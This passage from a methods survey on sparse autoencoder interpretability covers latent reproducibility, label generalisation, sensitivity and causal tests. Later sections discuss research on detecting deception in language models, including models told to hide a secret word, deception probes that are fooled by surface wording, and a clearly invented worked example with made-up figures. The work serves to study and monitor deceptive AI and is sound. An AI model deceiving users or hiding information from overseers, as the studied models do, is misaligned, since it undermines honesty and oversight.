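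The overlap grew with longer training and shrank with more latents or a higher L0. Lim and colleagues saw an extreme case on Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions. After training on a billion tokens, about 64% of latents recurred in all three seeds at an L0 of 64, but only 3% did at an L0 of 256. Most latents in the SAEs with the higher L0 rarely or never fired. Among those that fired at least 100 times in the evaluation data, about 16% recurred, so it helps to report the recurrence rate for live latents as well as for all latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also filters out latents whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less.

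*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should prioritize consistency between runs, and reports a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. The score averages the similarity of matched pairs of latents, so 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of latents are shared.

### Reconstruction settles before the latents do

More training data also makes latents more reproducible, even long after reconstruction has mostly stopped improving. Ghosh and colleagues trained four types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million.

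For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, loss recovered at 5 million tokens was already within one percentage point of the reference. Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores moved up and down without a steady trend. The matching results for the same model look very different:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
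| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

A latent has the "same partner" if the encoder and decoder matchings pair it with the same latent, however low the similarity. This is a weak measure because the two matchings already agree on every latent before training if each encoder starts as the transpose of its decoder, as is common.

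Matched latents can also have unrelated meanings. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens responded to medical topics, while its match responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

Two of the three example pairs have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from independent random weights. The SAEs may have shared initial weights, in which case the table could overstate how well latents recur across seeds. The rise in recurrence with more data would still be informative.

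Ghosh and colleagues also compared two ways of selecting activations. Random sampling keeps the original mix, while farthest-point sampling repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already selected. Farthest-point sampling favours activations with unusually large norms, and at 5 million tokens it raised the average norm on Gemma-2-2B by 29%. It gave higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons but worse reconstruction. These results are benchmark scores, so they don't show which method gives more reproducible latents.

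These results apply only indirectly to SAEs trained on a few thousand prompts, because the smaller budgets were samples of broad web text and training used each activation only once. The reference was also another SAE, so a latent could match one of its latents without matching a feature of the model.

### What a narrow dataset could change

Narrow data could make latents more reproducible. It contains fewer concepts, and its main ones occur more often, so each run has more examples of them. A smaller dictionary may then be enough, and the latents of smaller dictionaries tend to match better across runs.

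Training on narrow activations could also make an SAE's features less reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a random sample of the data approaches the one trained on all of it as the amount of data grows, but only if training finds the best solution and there is only one best set of latents. Narrow activations often vary along few directions, and an SAE with many spare latents may be able to divide up those directions in several equally good ways. More prompts of the same kind would not make one of those ways better than the others.

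*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* offers some evidence from GPT-2 Small. It compares OpenWebText with TinyStories, a large collection of simple children's stories, which is narrow but not small. The figures show how many latents matched between two seeds:

| Latents | TinyStories | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 71% | 83% |
| 6,144 | 71% | 66% |
| 12,288 | 56% | 55% |

Training on a narrower dataset had no consistent effect on whether features returned with another seed, although two seeds are too few to detect a modest effect. Changing the dataset altered the learned features much more than changing the seed did. Only 6% to 15% of latents matched between an SAE trained on TinyStories and SAEs trained on three broad collections, compared with 24% to 29% in the two reported comparisons between SAEs trained on broad collections.

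### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

When a latent does not return, the second SAE may still represent the same information with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues investigated this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they calculated the share of other runs with a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to the latent's own was at least 0.7. About 52% of latents returned in at least 95% of runs, and 10% returned in at most 5%.

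Removing unstable latents affected reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. More training helped at first, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

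To see how directions can change while the space they span stays the same, take four perpendicular directions $u_1, u_2, u_3, u_4$. One run might learn these four, and another might learn

$$\tfrac12(u_1+u_2+u_3+u_4),\quad \tfrac12(u_1+u_2-u_3-u_4),\quad \tfrac12(u_1-u_2+u_3-u_4),\quad \tfrac12(u_1-u_2-u_3+u_4).$$

Every cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no latent counts as shared, even though both sets span the same four-dimensional subspace.

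Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but found each of the 20 only about a quarter of the time. They still recovered the shared plane better than chance.

To measure this in real SAEs, let the columns of $D_B$ be the decoder directions of a group of latents in run B, and let $P$ project onto the $r$ main directions of the corresponding group in run A. The share of run B's group that lies in run A's subspace is

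$$\frac{\lVert P D_B\rVert_F^2}{\lVert D_B\rVert_F^2},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. In $n$ dimensions, a random subspace would score about $r/n$.

That baseline matters for GPT-2 because the unstable latents had an effective rank of about 60% to 65% of its 768 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would already contain about the same share of any direction's squared length. The synthetic experiment is good evidence that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not explain all the unstable latents in real models.

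Suppose five runs on a refusal dataset each give three latents that fire on refusals. The individual directions change from run to run, but the three-dimensional subspace they span does not. A researcher can then say that activations vary within this subspace when the model refuses, and can remove all three dimensions to test their effect. Removing the subspace found in another run should have the same effect. The researcher can't say that the model has exactly three refusal features, or attach a label such as "medical refusal" to one of the latents.

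A claim about a subspace also needs a comparison with principal components. If the three leading components span the same subspace, the researcher didn't need an SAE to find it.

### Resampling a small dataset

Retraining an SAE with a new seed can't reveal memorisation unless the training data also changes. Two SAEs trained on the same 2,000 prompts can both memorise all of them, and their latents will then match perfectly.

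The unit to resample is the whole prompt, with near-copies kept together, as when splitting the data for testing. Suvorikova and colleagues similarly resample whole documents to estimate the uncertainty of a comparison between two trained SAEs.

Sankaran (2021), in *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features*, and *Bootstrap Confidence Regions for Learned Feature Embeddings* (2022) use the bootstrap, which draws examples with replacement and retrains on each new sample. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them several times, and those repeats could encourage an SAE to memorise. Splitting the prompts into two halves avoids repeats and also gives a direct test for memorised prompts:

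1. Train the main SAE on the whole training set, then train ten more on the same data with different seeds.
2. Divide the training prompts at random into two halves and train one SAE on each, again with new seeds. Do this for ten different splits.
3. Match the main SAE's latents to those of each of the other 30 SAEs.
4. For each latent, count the seed runs in which it returns and the splits in which it returns in both halves.

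When the prompts are split in half and an autoencoder is trained on each half, a latent that has memorised one prompt should almost never return in both, because only one half contains that prompt. A latent for a concept that occurs in hundreds of prompts should return in both halves of most splits. Rare concepts are harder to judge because one half may contain too few examples. If a concept occurs in only six prompts, there is a 22% chance that one half gets fewer than two of them.

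All runs should use the same width, L0 and number of training steps. Each half of the data has half as many examples per latent as the full dataset, so this test somewhat underestimates how reproducible the main SAE's latents are.

If the dataset has several templates, the researcher should also split it by template. A latent that reappears across splits by prompt but not across splits by template may depend on one template's wording. Resampling can't test this if the dataset has only one template.

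Ten seed runs are justified because a few runs establish little about how reliably a latent returns. If a latent returns in all $R$ independent runs, the 95% lower confidence limit on its probability of returning is $0.05^{1/R}$, which is 37% for three runs, 74% for ten and 86% for twenty. This limit is only approximate for the split runs, because the splits reuse the same prompts.

For large SAEs, Lim and colleagues offer an alternative that needs less compute. They used six statistics from a single run to predict which latents would recur, with an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a latent's decoder direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours, and latents with closer neighbours were more likely to recur. This may not work on a small dataset, where latents that have memorised similar prompts would also lie close together. SAEs trained on small datasets are quick to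 train, so there is little reason to predict recurrence instead of retraining and checking.

The results should include:

- what varied between runs (starting weights, order of the data, prompts or templates)
- the number of distinct prompts in each run
- the matching rule, and the share of all latents and of live latents that pass it at several thresholds
- for each latent behind a claim, how often it returned across seeds and in both halves of a split
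- how strongly its activations correlate with those of its matches on held-out prompts

The fraction of latents counted as shared can depend heavily on the threshold, so it helps to use several. For BatchTopK SAEs on Qwen3-8B, Ghosh and colleagues found that 73% of latents were shared at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7.

### Stable artefacts

Runs can agree because they started from the same initialisation. Archetypal SAEs keep each decoder direction close to weighted averages of representative data points. Earlier work reported that they were unusually stable, but all its runs began with the same decoder directions. When Brzozowski and Chung (2026) randomised the initial directions in *Ablating Archetypes*, two archetypal SAEs ended up about twice as far apart as two ordinary TopK SAEs after 50 million tokens.

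One recommendation is to plot the distance between runs throughout training. If the distance starts high and falls, training on the data is making the runs more similar. If it starts at zero, as it does when two finetuning runs begin from the same general SAE, agreement at the end is weak evidence that the data caused it.

A large mean activation can also create false matches. Brzozowski and Chung grouped activations from Pythia-160M into clusters and found that the cluster centres had an average cosine similarity of 0.36, which fell to nearly zero after they subtracted the mean. The effect could be much stronger with prompts from one template. If the prompts' activations have an average similarity of 0.99, latents that point from the origin towards the activations of two unrelated prompts will easily pass a matching threshold of 0.7. Centring the activations before training removes this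 problem.

Matches can also arise by chance when the activations vary in few directions. Lim and colleagues tested for this by randomly rotating one of the two dictionaries, after which no pair reached a similarity of 0.7. But if all the latents lie in a 10-dimensional subspace, a given direction has about a 65% chance of a similarity above 0.7 with at least one of 128 random directions in that subspace. The one-to-one rule and the encoder comparison make chance matches less common. On narrow data, the random rotation should stay within the subspace that contains most of the variance, or the test will underestimate how often matches occur by chance.

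Some artefacts recur even with independent initialisations, centred data and new samples. For example, Makelov and colleagues' task SAEs split name order across many latents, and this recurs because such splitting lowers the training loss in every run.

A pattern in the dataset can also make a latent return. Academic formatting would correlate with harmlessness in almost any random half of Anthropic's synthetic biology prompts, so a latent that fires on formatting could return in each half and be mistaken for a sign of harmlessness.

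## Testing what a latent means outside its training set

A latent that appears in every run can still be mislabeled. Researchers usually label a latent by reading the examples that activate it most strongly. If those examples all come from one dataset, the label may describe the dataset instead of the latent. In a set of honest and deceptive prompts, a latent that responds to a stock phrase, a line break, long prompts or the topic of spying could have the same top examples as a latent for deception.

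### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The problem is older than SAEs. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. They passed 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and kept one 768-dimensional activation per sentence. For each neuron, they read the ten sentences from each dataset with the highest values. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each dataset, but not the same one:

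| Dataset | Sentences with the highest values on neuron 221 |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | Events introduced by a date |
| Novels | Someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across the four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns. Top examples for random directions also had patterns in 82% of sets, so a clear pattern among top examples is not evidence that the model uses the direction.

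Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to geometry. Each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from the same part of the region and resemble each other. In another dataset, the sentences furthest along the same direction lie in a different part of the space and have different content. Some directions have a consistent meaning everywhere, but others have one only within a single dataset's region.

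SAE training is meant to find better directions than neurons or random vectors, so the interpretability illusion may be weaker for latents. But narrow training data covers only one region of activation space, and nothing in the training favours directions that keep their meaning elsewhere. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

### Examples at every strength, and on broad data

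If a latent fires on 5,000 tokens, the 20 strongest examples are 0.4% of them. The rest may look quite different, and Smith and colleagues say that one known flaw of SAEs is weak activations that don't seem interpretable. A simple check is to divide the latent's non-zero values into five bands, draw 20 examples from each, and mix in 20 where it doesn't fire, with every example from a different prompt. A reader who can't see the values then marks the examples that fit the label. If only the strongest band fits, the label needs a threshold, such as "refusal, when the value is above 2".

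This check can't reveal a confound that is present throughout the dataset, so the next step is to test the latent on general text and ordinary conversations. The latent may fire on the labelled concept, fire on something else, or not fire at all. A failure to fire tells us little unless the sample contains the concept. In an experiment described below, even 2 million tokens of text contained too few activating examples for many latents in a public SAE.

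Two precautions matter for an SAE trained on narrow data. An SAE trained only on last-token activations should get last-token activations here too, with the same chat formatting. The average activation also differs between the two kinds of text. If $w$ is the latent's encoder direction, and $\mu_{\text{broad}}$ and $\mu_{\text{narrow}}$ are the two averages, the latent's average pre-activation changes by

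$$w\cdot(\mu_{\text{broad}}-\mu_{\text{narrow}}).$$

A large shift can make the latent fire on everything or nothing, regardless of what it represents. Even then, the broad examples with the highest pre-activations are worth reading.

### Minimal pairs

Broad text shows what else activates a latent, but wording and behaviour still tend to occur together in it. Minimal pairs separate them by changing one and holding the other fixed. For refusal, a full set has four kinds of prompt:

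| | The model refuses | The model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful wording | A request for help with a robbery | A request to count the words in that same text |
| Harmless wording | A polite request for a neighbour's medical records | A request for a recipe |

The columns have to reflect what the model actually does, because a model may refuse to count the words in a harmful text. If $a_{wb}$ is the latent's average value, with $w = 1$ for the suspicious wording and $b = 1$ for the behaviour, then

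$$\text{behaviour effect} = \tfrac12\big[(a_{11}-a_{10})+(a_{01}-a_{00})\big],$$

$$\text{wording effect} = \tfrac12\big[(a_{11}-a_{01})+(a_{10}-a_{00})\big].$$

A refusal latent should have a large behaviour effect and a wording effect near zero. Most narrow datasets contain only the top left and bottom right cells of the table, so the two effects can't be told apart.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, ran a similar test on two existing linear probes for deception. They wrote prompts that resemble deception but lack the intent to deceive, such as sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, and an actor or translator repeating a deceptive line. The probes often classified these as deceptive. An SAE latent chosen because it separates the same training examples could fail in the same way.

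### Precision and sensitivity

Minimal pairs can show that a latent's label is wrong, while precision and sensitivity measure how well the label predicts when the latent fires. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that fit the label, and sensitivity is the share of texts fitting the label on which the latent fires.

Precision depends on how common the concept is. If a latent fires on a fraction $r$ of texts with the concept and $q$ of texts without it, and the concept occurs in a share $s$ of the texts, then

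$$\text{precision} = \frac{rs}{rs+q(1-s)}.$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $q = 0.01$, the latent's precision is 99% on a balanced dataset but 48% on chat data where one reply in 100 is a refusal.

Low sensitivity is harder to notice, because nobody sees the examples that a latent missed. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure it without a written label:

1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the latent, ten of them its strongest examples.
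2. Have a language model write ten new texts like them.
3. Run the new texts through the model and the SAE.
4. Calculate the share of the new texts on which the latent fires.

They applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Of the 1,347 latents with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts were bad imitations, human judges compared them with the originals without knowing the source of each. The judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples.

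About 6% of the latents with high scores miss at least half of what they appear to detect. The figure for all latents could be higher or lower, because Tian and colleagues kept only 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled. They left out latents with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens and latents that often stopped firing when an example was shortened.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, use paraphrases instead. They define the sensitivity of latent $i$ as

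$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,i\text{ fires on }x}\;P_{x'\sim\text{Para}(x)}\big[i\text{ fires on }x'\big],$$

where $\text{Para}(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of $x$. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 at three widths and three values of $k$. Sensitivity fell for rare latents, meaning those that fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations:

| Setting varied | Values | Average sensitivity of rare latents |
|---|---|---|
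| $k$ | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
| Width | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, so choosing $k$ by reconstruction would favour the less reliable latents. They are less reliable because, with a larger $k$, more latents have nearly the same value around the cutoff between those TopK keeps and those it drops, and a small change in wording can reorder them. Of the latents closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. A latent's distance from the cutoff is therefore worth recording next to its label.

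One training term keeps active latents ranked above their rivals on a paraphrase. Adding it raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555 on new GPT-2 texts but made no clear difference on Gemma-2-9B. The measurement is also complicated because Huang and colleagues trained the SAEs mainly on single tokens but measured sensitivity on an average over each text's tokens, which may behave differently. Still, the result is a reason not to raise L0 freely. Choosing an L0 at the higher end of a plausible range, as advised earlier, protects latents from mixing but may make the rare ones less dependable.

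Both methods begin with texts on which the latent already fires. If every such text contains the template's key phrase and the paraphrases keep it, a latent that detects only the phrase will score well. On a narrow dataset, the test therefore needs new templates that share none of the original wording. A hundred new prompts, each based on a different original, are enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about six percentage points.

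Larger changes in form lower sensitivity further. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested published labels for Gemma-3-27B latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. At layer 53, these latents missed 7% of English paraphrases, 26% of Serbian translations in Latin script, and 35% of the same translations in Cyrillic. Selecting latents on English and Russian texts exaggerates the gap between languages but can't explain the gap between the two scripts. A manual check found the labels largely accurate on the latents' top examples.

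Researchers can also test a label by having a language model write texts that fit it, then checking whether those texts activate the latent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs. Texts written from that label didn't activate the latent, which fires on the word "Hates" in film titles.

### Whether "reasoning" latents follow surface words

Several papers have identified latents for reasoning by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary text. The two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary, since solutions are full of words such as "wait" and "let". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such latents respond to more than these words.

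They tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, using six language models. For each combination, they took the 100 latents whose peak activation differed most, in standard deviations, between reasoning text and web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens or phrases that most strongly activated each latent into web text that contained no reasoning. This significantly raised activation for 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination.

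Those figures include small effects, and Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the tokens and kept the strongest effect, so some of the findings are probably due to chance. In the 14 combinations reported in the main text, 23% to 66% of latents showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. Even at 23%, many supposed reasoning latents respond strongly to isolated words.

The latents that did not respond to inserted tokens went through a harder test. A language model guessed what each latent detects, then wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate it and paraphrases of real reasoning meant not to. Non-reasoning text counted against a latent if it produced an activation at least half as high as the latent's maximum on the original reasoning. A paraphrase counted against it if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 latents tested met the criteria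 for a reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or academic phrases such as "We are given".

The second test is strict. The language model had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, so a latent that was right 95% of the time could fail. The result is good evidence against the label "reasoning" for these latents, but it doesn't measure their precision or sensitivity. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many latents.

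They offer an explanation of why sparsity favours surface words. Suppose an activation contains a fixed cue of length $a$ in one direction, and a varied part of typical length $b$ spread over $m$ other perpendicular directions. Each of those $m$ directions has a coefficient of about $b/\sqrt{m}$. With an L1 penalty of $\lambda$, the best code shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coefficient smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero.

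For example, let $a = b = 1$, $m = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.4$. The cue keeps a value of 0.8. The other coefficients are typically around 0.1, well below the cutoff of 0.2, so the code retains only about 1% of the varied part's squared length, even though the dictionary contains every correct direction. A dataset built from a template always contains a phrase that accompanies the behaviour, and this calculation suggests why an SAE may represent that phrase better than a behaviour expressed in many ways. Real SAEs can learn other directions, so the calculation is only an illustration.

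### Transfer to new datasets

Some evidence about transfer is encouraging. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that latents from SAEs trained only on Claude 3 Sonnet's text activations also responded to images of the same concepts. One latent fired both on discussions of security vulnerabilities and on vulnerable code. They call these observations very preliminary, and their SAEs were trained on broad data rather than a small, task-specific set.

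Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, measured transfer for an abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They searched 131,000-latent Gemma Scope SAEs for the latents that best predicted this on 2,000 questions about short passages, half of them unanswerable. They then tested the chosen latents, along with a linear probe trained on the same questions, on other kinds of question:

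| Test set | Examples | What makes a question unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training set | 1,800 | The passage doesn't contain the answer |
| Similar questions from another source | 484 | The passage doesn't contain the answer |
| Yes-or-no questions | 2,000 | The passage comes from a different question |
| Equations | 2,000 | A variable has no stated value |
| Ages of named people | 600 | The name is invented instead of a film star's |

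On the original source, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and the probe about 90%. Elsewhere, the latents ranged from almost random to better than the probe, according to the conference abstract. At layer 31, several latents and the probe did well on equations. A few latents matched the probe on the similar questions, but the latents did badly on the yes-or-no questions, and the probe did badly on the ages. Adding more latents to the classifier made it more accurate on the original source, but elsewhere it did no better than the best single latent.

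Rewording the prompt template in five ways made no noticeable difference to either method. The failures appeared only when the questions came from a different dataset. Testing on paraphrases alone would have made the latents look robust, so they also need to be tested on new datasets.

Heindrich and colleagues searched separately on each dataset and always found a latent with at least 80% accuracy. So the SAE contained useful latents for each kind of question, but searching on one dataset didn't identify which latents would work on the others. The researchers mostly scored latents by their values before the threshold, so a latent could score well on texts where it never fires.

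Smith and colleagues got a clearer result on harmful requests, in the experiment where linear probes beat every SAE they tried. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different sources. The two sets also used different jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, and different harmless tasks involving harmful text. The training tasks were counting the words or ignoring one instruction in a list, while the test tasks were repeating the text in capitals or finding synonyms.

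A linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B scored an AUROC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on data from a new distribution. No single latent from the original SAE could fit even the training set well. Combinations of about 20 latents fitted it and passed an ordinary held-out test, but did noticeably worse on the new distribution. Finetuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

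They also trained probes on the SAE's reconstructions. With the original Gemma Scope SAE, these probes scored 0.002 below a probe on the raw activations on ordinary held-out prompts, and 0.048 below it on the new distribution. The SAE had discarded information that was useful mainly on the new distribution.

The linear probe probably transferred better here than in the answerability study because its training set already included disguised harmful requests and harmless tasks with harmful wording. Smith and colleagues had also removed misleading formatting, partly by using SAE latents. On deception, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that SAE latents on Gemma-2-27B generally did about as well as raw activations or slightly worse. All these SAEs were trained on far more varied data than a few thousand prompts, so a latent from a small, narrow SAE should not be assumed to transfer without testing.

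### Causal tests

The tests so far concern when a latent fires. A causal test changes the latent's direction in the model's activations and measures what happens to the output. Ablation replaces the value along the decoder direction $d$ with the average from a reference set, using the formula given earlier for dense latents. Steering adds the direction, for example as

$$x' = x + \gamma f_{\max}\,d,$$

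where $f_{\max}$ is the latent's highest value on the dataset and $\gamma$ sets the strength. A complete test measures:

- how often the behaviour occurs on held-out prompts, judged from the model's output
- the same on templates or datasets that the SAE never saw
- unrelated abilities, such as the loss on general text and accuracy on a standard benchmark
- the effect of random directions, with an edit of the same length on every prompt
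- the effect of the difference of means, also scaled to the same length

An ablation moves each prompt's activation by a different amount, $d\cdot\bar{x}_{\text{ref}} - d\cdot x$. To match it, the researcher can move each activation by the same amount along a random unit vector. The test should also cover several strengths, because a large enough change in any direction can alter the output, as in the galaxy model described earlier.

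Measuring other abilities during steering helps distinguish a latent that controls the intended behavior from an edit that damages the model. When Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B with each of its top three "reasoning" latents, accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 38% to 14%, 20% and 33%. Without a random direction for comparison, we can't tell whether the first two latents interfere with reasoning in particular or whether the edit was too strong.

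In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) applied causal tests to SAEs trained on 1,000 truthful and 1,000 deceptive statements, using DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters). Kapelko ablated up to 50 "deception" latents, finetuned the model on the deceptive statements, and repeated this ten times. A deception score fell after each ablation and recovered after each finetuning. Perplexity on general text (lower is better) rose from 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is spread through the model and hard to remove.

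The experiment doesn't support that conclusion well. The score divides a latent's highest value on the deceptive statements by its average value on the truthful ones. A latent that has memorised one deceptive statement and never fires on a truthful one therefore scores far higher than a latent that fires on every deceptive statement and a few truthful ones. The recovery was measured by this score, not by counting false answers. Most of the rise in perplexity came during finetuning, which might have caused it without any ablation. Kapelko acknowledges that ablating random latents would have strengthened the evidence.

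### Why an effect does not confirm the label

A label describes when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder. Steering and the ablation above use only the decoder direction, so adding a latent's direction can strongly affect refusals even if the latent fires on something other than refusals.

The decoder direction may also align only partly with the direction that controls the behaviour. If their cosine similarity is 0.3, adding a vector of length 10 along the decoder direction moves the activation by 3 along the controlling direction, which may be enough to change the output. A latent can also affect a behaviour by making the model write a particular word. Ma and colleagues point out that steering with a latent for "wait" can make the model write "wait" more often, which may change the rest of its answer even if the latent doesn't represent reflection.

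Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) labeled a set of latents "deception" in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, but whether that label is correct remains open. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer component's output from its input. In 100 prompts, they gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it in various phrasings to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. They counted an answer as deceptive if it didn't reveal the word. They found 112 "deception" latents by tracing connections from words such as "private" and "confidential", and kept those that could flip an answer.

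Lowering the ten most common latents made the model reveal the word in every case where it had kept it secret. This shows that the latents influence the model's behavior, but latents for secrecy words, or for the instruction to keep something hidden, would explain the result as well as latents for deception. Raising the ten latents made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had kept it secret. One would not expect those extra reveals if raising the latents simply increased deception. The controls were random groups of the other deception latents, so they show that the top ten matter more than the rest, but not how the top ten compare with a random direction or the difference of means.

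A causal test that finds no effect doesn't prove a label wrong either, because other latents may carry the same information. Gupta and colleagues also cite evidence that the best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best one for steering it. Their example of a well-supported causal claim is the work on the refusal direction, in which the researchers also checked that removing the direction left general benchmark scores near their usual level.

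### A hypothetical case

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports latents that activate almost exclusively under one type of instruction, either truthful or deceptive. Such a latent might represent deception or only the instruction's wording. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes system prompt tokens when training its deception probes, because the prompt contains the words "honest" and "deceptive", which would make the task trivial. This removes the most obvious shortcut, but attention can still carry information about those words to later tokens.

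In this invented example, a researcher has 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive prompts. Every deceptive prompt includes the phrase "keep the real answer to yourself", and the honest ones ask for an accurate answer. The researcher trains an SAE with 128 latents on last-token activations. One latent separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out prompts, far above what selection by chance could produce. The same latent appears with every seed and in both halves of every split. A language model labels it "the assistant is about to deceive the user".

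Examples from every activation band fit the label, because almost every prompt that activates the latent comes from the deceptive template. In ordinary conversations, the latent activates most strongly on a quiz in which the assistant must wait for the user's guess, the planning of a surprise party, and a request not to spoil a film. The researcher suspects that the phrase activates the latent, so she writes 200 prompts for each combination of phrase and behaviour and checks the model's answers to confirm which ones are false.

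| Prompt | Model's answer | Average value | Share on which the latent fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the phrase | False | 3.1 | 96% |
| With the phrase | True | 2.8 | 91% |
| Without the phrase | False | 0.3 | 12% |
| Without the phrase | True | 0.1 | 4% |

The wording effect is 2.75 and the behaviour effect is 0.25. On these 800 prompts, the latent detects false answers with 54% sensitivity and 53% precision, hardly better than guessing. The held-out AUROC of 0.99 was correct, but all the held-out prompts shared the template.

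The researcher then ablates the latent and counts false answers. The difference of means comes from the original prompts, and every edit has the same length.

| Edit | False answers, original template | False answers, new templates without the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| The latent's direction | 35% | 86% |
| A random direction | 91% | 88% |
| The difference of means | 20% | 70% |

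The direction clearly influences the model's answers, since a random edit of the same length does almost nothing. It does this by weakening an instruction that leads to false answers in this one template, and the model gives false answers just as readily when something else prompts them. If the researcher had run only the first column, the result would have looked like proof of a deception latent. The difference of means does better on the new templates, although most of its effect also seems to come from the phrase.

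"An instruction to hold back an answer" is a better label, and the researcher can test it the same way, using such instructions without any of the original words. To look for deception itself, the researcher needs a new training set where the phrase appears equally often with true and false answers, and the false answers come from many different instructions.
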